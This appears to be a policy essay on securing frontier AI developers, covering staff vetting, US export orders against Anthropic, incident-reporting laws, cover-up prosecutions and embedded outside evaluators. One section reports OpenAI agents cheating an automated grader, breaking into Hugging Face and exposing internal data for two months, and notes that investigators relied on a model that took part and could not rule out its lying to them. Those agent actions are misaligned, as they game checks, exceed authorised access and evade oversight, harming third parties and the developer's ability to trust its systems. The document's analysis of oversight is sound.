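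A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, because his known thefts from Google began three years later. The SL5 draft's rules would have required him to declare his second jobs, foreign contacts and travel. He would presumably have lied, but checking one false declaration against an airline booking could have given Google grounds to suspend his access long before December 2023. Dual authorisation could be undermined by colleagues who help each other break the rules, as one did when he scanned Ding's badge for him.

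### The government's moves of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government offered companies help with vetting individuals who work with frontier models. In a separate move that month, it shut out foreign staff as a class.

On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared intelligence on threats, joint security exercises and help with vetting staff. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes the effort as voluntary.

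The 120 days ended on 3 October. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish what they agree with companies, and does not specify which staff they would vet, which files they would search or who would make the decision. If an agency only passes on a warning, the company still decides and the employee still answers to the company. An agency that could itself refuse someone access would have real power over that person, but the memorandum does not let agencies refuse access to a company's unclassified work.

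A week later, on 12 June, the government took a much cruder measure. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter and adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

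The letter applied to staff inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under US export rules, someone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing an engineer a controlled design in a California office can therefore require the same licence as sending it abroad. The rules count an engineer on an H-1B visa as a foreign person, but not US citizens, green card holders, or people with refugee status or asylum.

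Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled both models for all users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice.

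On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5, so Anthropic still needed a licence to give its foreign staff that model. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

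The order's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown point out that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

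The order shows how quickly a public authority can change what staff may access. One letter to the company was enough, and officials did not have to examine any employees. For the same reason, the order was a poor test of trustworthiness. At any company where more than one in twenty honest employees is a foreign person, excluding all foreign persons produces more false alarms than the check in the invented example, and would still miss a thief with a US passport.

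### An engineer's right to answer the evidence

William Greene was an engineer and the general manager of a company that made flight simulators and other equipment for the US armed forces. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged links to communists. Greene said that the suspect associations were mostly his former wife's, and that he had met Soviet officials to sell them his company's products. The company had no complaint about his work, but he lost his job, which paid $18,000 a year. He could not find another job in aeronautics and became an architectural draftsman at $4,400 a year.

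Greene had hearings, but the government called no witnesses against him. The officials relied on confidential statements from people he could not question, some of whom the officials had never met. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), holding that the Defense Department could not use this procedure to take away the job of a contractor's employee unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorised it. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow the procedure with that authorisation.

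President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gives contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, with exceptions, a chance to cross-examine witnesses. At the Energy Department, an administrative judge questions the employee and other witnesses. In DOE's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, the department acknowledged that an employee could not use an appeal to present evidence of further rehabilitation since the record closed, and said that new evidence belonged in the hearing. The courts add little protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since generally refused to review whether an agency was right to deny one. That leaves room for an administration to withdraw clearances for political reasons.

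An employee who loses SenL-5 status at an AI company would have less protection than Greene won, because his case limited what the government could do and doesn't require a private employer to hold a hearing when it lowers someone's sensitivity level. If government vetting comes to AI companies through informal partnerships, an agency's secret warning could end an employee's career without any official decision to challenge. A law that gave the government a role in vetting could also require written reasons and an independent hearing.

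### Reliable for whom

Vetting tests whether a person is likely to steal, spy, take bribes or be careless. It was not designed to test whether they would defy an employer to obey the law. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* says that one part of federal vetting looks at whether a person "obeys laws, follows workplace rules, and demonstrates loyalty to United States". These usually go together, but they can conflict. If a chief executive wants an event left out of a legally required report, the incident responder can obey either the law or the boss, and nobody can tell which from the responder's clean finances and lack of foreign ties.

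Vetting may even select against people who would refuse. SEAD-4's guideline on personal conduct treats unwillingness to comply with rules as a concern. The federal guidance on insider threats that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as warning signs. There is good evidence that these signs precede some insider crimes, but an engineer who has spent months objecting to weak safeguards may look just as disgruntled. Under a private scheme, the managers who heard those objections can help decide whether to suspend the engineer's access.

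A government clearance only partly changes this. Its holder signs a confidentiality agreement with the United States, and so owes a public authority a direct duty to keep secrets. The SL5 draft lists obligations for each of its five levels, but none requires telling a public authority about a danger. A regulator could make such a duty a condition of access to the weights, and so could a licence for custodians.

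## Legal duties to report, for companies and for individuals

A legislature can also require reports directly, without licensing or vetting anyone first. It can put the duty on the company, which is then penalized if nobody tells the regulator, or on individuals, so that an engineer or security officer who fails to report can be fined or imprisoned. The new laws on frontier AI put the duty on the company. Employees are subject to older criminal laws, which punish lying and concealment but seldom punish a failure to report.

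### What the company must report

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
2. Harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes real
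3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if someone dies or is injured as a result
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

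The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word but shortened the deadline. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed 15 days and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators got 72 hours instead. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial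 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
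| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million, in a May 2026 amendment | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |

Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. New York's penalties come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois figures come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026).

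The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but these laws set no fine if they don't. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An executive who wanted to hide an incident would probably worry more about lawsuits and lost customers than about the fine.

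Reports in all three states are exempt from public-records laws, and California will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027. An incident responder who suspects that management held back a report therefore cannot use public records to check whether it was filed. The responder can file one as a member of the public, but California's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review others.

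Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Freshfields note that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55. Latham & Watkins give the Article 73 deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days after a possible death and two days for widespread infringements.

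A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines for reporting under Article 55. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The clock starts when the company knows of, or reasonably suspects, a causal link between its model and the incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise delay.

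### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt

Suppose an employee with custody of a model's weights copies them and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. On the natural reading of SB 53's first clause, the company does not have to report the theft unless it leads to death or bodily injury.

The second clause gives little support for a duty to report, because the loss has to arise from something the model does, and here a human did the copying. The size of the loss is less of an obstacle, since the statute counts intangible property and a company might well value its stolen weights at more than $1 billion. The case for a report would be much stronger if the model had copied itself out of the company's control. The 24-hour deadline doesn't create a duty to report the theft either, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident.

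On the published facts, the unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026 would not have counted, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July would have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth clause describes or had hurt someone.

A narrow definition of critical safety incident limits the number of trivial reports. An engineer who opens the wrong folder has had unauthorised access to weights, and a state office with a few staff would learn little from hundreds of such reports. California could avoid most of them by requiring a report only when weights leave the company's control. The part of SB 53 that protects employees who report uses a wider definition, which includes damage to or loss of property.

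The EU code comes closer to covering the sale. Its five-day deadline applies to exfiltration of weights even without injury, and the glossary at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines exfiltration to include access by an "unauthorised actor". A company could still dispute that the deadline applies, because the same glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company would have to argue that losing the weights, its most valuable asset, was not serious harm to property.

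### The general laws that reach an employee

All three states put the duty on the "frontier developer", the person who trains the model. In law a person can be a corporation, and an engineer who trains a model at work does so for the company. New York's Act and the May 2026 amendment to Illinois's bill come closest to singling out individuals. Both require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries. Neither requires the contacts to report incidents personally.

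Several federal crimes can apply to an employee who helps to hide one.

| Crime | What the person must do | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructing an agency | Corruptly obstruct a proceeding before a federal agency | 5 years |
| False statements | Knowingly lie about a material fact in a federal matter, or cover it up by a scheme | 5 years |
| Falsifying records | Alter, falsify or destroy a record to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not begun | 20 years |
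| Misprision of felony | Know of a federal felony, conceal it and fail to report it | 3 years |

Courts require an act of concealment as well as silence for misprision, so it does not impose a general duty to report crime. If the custodian sells the weights, a colleague who finds out and says nothing has probably committed no federal crime. But if the colleague relabels the transfer as routine maintenance, that may be misprision, because stealing trade secrets is a felony. The colleague could then go to prison, even though SB 53 did not require the company to report the sale.

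These laws cover federal matters. If an employee helps send a false report only to California, any liability would generally arise under state law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company, not the employee, pays the fine.

### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan prosecuted computer crime for the US government before he became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how companies protect customers' data, was then investigating a 2014 breach at Uber. Sullivan helped prepare the company's answers, and on 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security.

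Ten days later a hacker emailed him. Two men had used stolen credentials to download records on about 57 million Uber users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and they wanted a six-figure sum. The method closely resembled the one used in 2014.

Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through Uber's bug-bounty programme, which normally paid honest researchers up to $10,000 for finding flaws. They signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, knew about the plan to treat the payment as a bounty. Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC about the second breach, and the company kept negotiating a settlement without mentioning it.

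In 2017 Sullivan sent Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, an account of the breach that left out the theft of the data. Khosrowshahi's team investigated, disclosed the theft to the FTC and the public that November, and dismissed Sullivan and Craig Clark, a lawyer who had worked on the response. By then the hackers had broken into another company and tried to extort it too.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and of misprision. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, but warned that the next security officer in a similar case should expect prison. Clark testified under an immunity agreement, and Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what its staff had done and cooperating. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

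On appeal, Sullivan argued that the confidentiality agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

Sullivan hid a breach from an agency that was already asking about Uber's security, and he used false documents to do it. The case did not make it a federal crime merely to suffer a breach or to announce one late. Security officers learned to bring in the lawyers who deal with the regulator, to keep a written record of who decided what, and not to call extortion a bounty. They also learned that a chief executive's knowledge of a plan does not protect the person who carries it out.

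### SolarWinds and its security chief

SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates, and up to about 18,000 customers installed them before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Much of the case concerned a security statement on the company's website, which described strong password rules and access controls. Brown had written in an internal 2018 presentation that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state". The SEC also claimed that the company had misled investors after the attack, and that its poor cybersecurity broke a rule on internal accounting controls.

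Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the accounting claim and the claims about what the company disclosed after the attack. He let the fraud claims over the website statement go ahead against both Brown and the company. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

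Brown therefore never faced a trial, and no court decided whether he had misled anyone. The 2024 ruling still gives security officers a reason to check public claims about security against what they tell colleagues. Some may have drawn the worse lesson that they should write fewer candid memos. A frontier developer's security chief faces a similar choice whenever the company publishes a safety framework that the chief knows it is not following.

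### Two cases at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Even 10 days is more than three times the 72 hours allowed by New York's law, but that law was not yet in force. California's SB 53 would have required a report only if the incident met its narrow definition, and the report would have gone to California, not Australia. Australian law on data breaches puts the duty to report mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it does not know about. The dates are evidence that OpenAI reported late, but not that it covered up the incident, because they do not show whether anyone there argued for telling Australia sooner.

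More is known about who decided in the Tumbler Ridge case. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

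OpenAI had banned the account at the time. After the shooting, it said it had not referred the account to police because the conversations had not shown the credible and imminent risk of serious harm that its policy required. It then contacted the police, and later told the Canadian government that it would refer such an account under its revised criteria.

Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. But when the employees who wanted to call the police made their case to the company's leaders and the leaders refused, no law required the employees to go further. SB 53 would not have applied, because a user's plan to attack a school falls outside all four clauses of its definition. Nor would misprision, which concerns a felony already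 committed. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but has no similar general rule for threats of violence.

### Whether staff should owe a report themselves

A personal duty to report would help staff resist pressure to keep quiet. At present, an incident responder whose chief executive wants an event left out of a report can appeal to conscience or to company policy, which the chief executive can change. Under a personal duty, the responder could reply that keeping quiet is a crime and that no manager can waive the duty. Cover-ups would also be harder to organise, since everyone who knew about the event would have a reason to report it to protect themselves.

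California already requires teachers, doctors and others who work with children to report suspected child abuse to the police or a child welfare agency. Telling a supervisor is not enough, and the supervisor may not block the report. Failing to report can bring up to six months in jail. Britain lets staff in banks and similar businesses report suspected money laundering to an officer the firm has appointed for the purpose, who must then decide whether to tell the National Crime Agency. Staff who stay silent can face up to five years in prison. The Californian model seems better suited to AI staff, because in the Tumbler Ridge case the concern reached the company's leaders and they did not pass it on.

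Over-reporting is a serious danger. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled banks that face large fines for missing a case of money laundering. When the fines are too high, banks report almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. The problem would probably be worse with chatbot conversations. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger, but few of them plan an attack, and an employee who risked jail for missing one who did would report most of them to the police. This is a strong argument against a broad duty to report worrying users, but a much weaker one against a duty to report the theft of model weights, which should be rare and leaves a record.

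Personal liability can also fall on whoever is easiest to blame. In the Uber case, the security chief was convicted and the chief executive was never charged. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit fined Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million over failures that included not reporting suspicious activity. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work in the money-transfer industry. Haider had real authority at MoneyGram, but a junior responder at an AI company would not, and might be blamed for a decision made several levels above them.

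A duty that begins with knowledge also gives people a reason to avoid knowing. A prudent executive may stop asking for details, and an engineer may avoid opening a log. Lawmakers can extend the duty to people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion, as Britain does for money laundering, but that pushes anxious staff back towards reporting everything. Requiring the company to keep logs that a regulator can inspect would do more, because the regulator could then discover the event even if staff had avoided learning about it.

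A narrow duty would avoid much of this. It could cover three things staff can recognise without judging how dangerous a model is: weights that left the company without approval, a security log altered to hide an event, and an incident report the employee knows to be false. The law could punish deliberate concealment but not honest mistakes.

A reporting duty could also bind the chief executive personally. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. If a frontier developer's chief executive had to sign each incident report on similar terms, a responder told to leave something out could ask whether the chief executive was willing to sign the report without it.

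## People inside a company who answer to someone outside it

In several industries, a law or an agreement with the government places people inside companies who owe duties, such as reporting, to an outside body. If a frontier AI developer had such a person, an incident responder whose chief executive wanted to hide an event could report it to that person. A regulator would also have someone inside the company who knew where to look for information.

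But the holder of the post has to get along with the company every day. Whether the outside duty survives that depends mostly on five things:

1. who appoints the holder
2. who pays them
3. who can dismiss them
4. what they may see
5. where their reports go, and what the recipient can do about them

Defence contracting, aviation and telecoms have all tried this design, with different terms and different results.

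### Security officers at US defence contractors

A company that wants classified US contracts needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it may hold secrets. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for such companies, it must appoint a facility security officer who is a cleared employee and a US citizen. The company pays the officer's salary. Its senior managers choose the officer and can replace them, though the company must tell the government when they do.

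The officer oversees the protection of classified material and so hears about most of what goes wrong with it. The company must report leaks, suspicious contacts and damaging information about cleared employees to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and possible espionage to the FBI. The officer normally files these reports on the company's behalf. A federal appeals court held in 1967 that employees cannot sue a contractor for defamation over such reports.

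The company appoints and pays the officer and can dismiss them, so most of the officer's power comes from the agency that receives the reports. That agency inspects contractors and can take away a company's facility clearance, which would end its classified work. An executive who tells the officer to hide a leak therefore risks losing a large part of the business.

That threat is less effective when the concern is about one employee. In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, who had a secret clearance through a Navy subcontractor, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard. A Navy investigation found that his employer had learned the month before that he was hearing voices. The company withdrew his access and restored it within days, without sending the government a report. Managers had treated the information as rumour, which the rules bar contractors from reporting.

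The government requires more when a foreign company owns the contractor. Under some agreements, the board must include US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the contractor or its owner. The government must approve each of them, and their job is to keep the owner away from classified work.

A frontier developer with no classified contracts needs neither kind of post.

### Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

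The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. It then moved Boeing to Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority at the time of the 737 MAX. They owed the FAA an honest judgment on whether a design met the rules, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

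In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The public learned of the survey only after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

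In its final report, published in 2020, the U.S. House transportation committee found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who certified for the FAA agreed to this. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the certifying employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

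The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. A Boeing employee thinking of taking a concern to the agency might reasonably have wondered whether it would back them.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA has had to approve each new certifying employee since 2022 and assign them an adviser from its own staff. The law also made it illegal for Boeing employees to interfere with certification work, and the FAA can fine individuals who do. In 2021, before the approvals began, the FAA interviewed 32 certifying employees, and about a third described problems with pressure or independence.

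By February 2024, Boeing had reorganised its certifying staff so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that month that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Congress had given the FAA a say in who was appointed to the certifying jobs, but had let Boeing keep control of their pay.

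The FAA's strongest power was to take back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors issue it instead. Boeing got part of that job back only in September 2025.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened a centre in Banbury in 2010 where security-cleared staff searched its products for weaknesses on behalf of Britain's government and phone companies. Huawei owned the centre, employed the staff and paid for everything. In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself.

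The government let Huawei keep paying the centre's staff, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took the lead in choosing the senior ones. In 2014 an oversight board led by a GCHQ official began work, with members from government departments, phone companies and Huawei. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and reported no major concerns.

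The centre's findings support the auditors' view. In one version of one Huawei product, staff found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, some of them long out of date. The oversight board published this in 2019 as part of a harsh report on Huawei's engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

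However, the centre could not repair what it found, because the products' developers were in China. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board reported in 2019 that the company had made no material progress on problems from the year before. The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, since Huawei's process for building software did not reliably produce the same result twice. The board said it could offer only limited assurance. (Anyone who tests an AI model has a similar problem if the company changes the model or its safeguards after the test.)

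British ministers eventually acted against Huawei for another reason. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could not vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. In July ministers told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

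These people embarrassed Huawei in public even though it paid their salaries. The House committee did not find that Boeing's certifying staff had shown the same independence. Huawei's staff were probably more independent partly because the government vetted them, helped choose their bosses and read all their findings, and partly because they had never helped to design the products or promised a delivery date.

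### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

No outsider had a comparable position at OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat by trying to get false solutions past an automated grader, and they attacked Hugging Face as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the grader. By then the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months and had exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

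OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer but still leaves out most of the two months.

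They had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. Greenblatt wrote that its analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk said the model was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The three did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had lied.

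The public still got 91 pages that OpenAI had not written. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the length of the visit, and those choices caused most of the inquiry's limits. No law required OpenAI to let METR in at all.

### The pledges of September 2026 and the White House accord

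On 12 September, less than three weeks after the METR report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access permanent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he asked every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, people from an outside body who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day.

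On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising to use independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president and might suffer politically, but it would not break the law. The wording is also loose enough to cover very different arrangements. Anthropic describes it as a commitment to work with "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI cites it to support a programme much narrower than the one Altman had promised.

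### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic's fees, but a partner that hopes to sell Claude to clients has a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently.

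METR's arrangement with Anthropic began on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

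METR may also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. Most of Anthropic's evaluators get less access. There are three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

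Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, including by holding no equity in the company. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has little need for fees from the companies it examines.

### What OpenAI signed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The published terms make it possible to compare two of them with METR's position at Anthropic.

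| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A small team for six weeks |
| What they see | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects whom they may talk to | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
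| Publishing | No approval needed; narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

The team from Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. But Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

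Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power and workspace and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish any requests OpenAI declines. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

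METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work is narrower than what METR proposed in October. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire also plans to publish some results.

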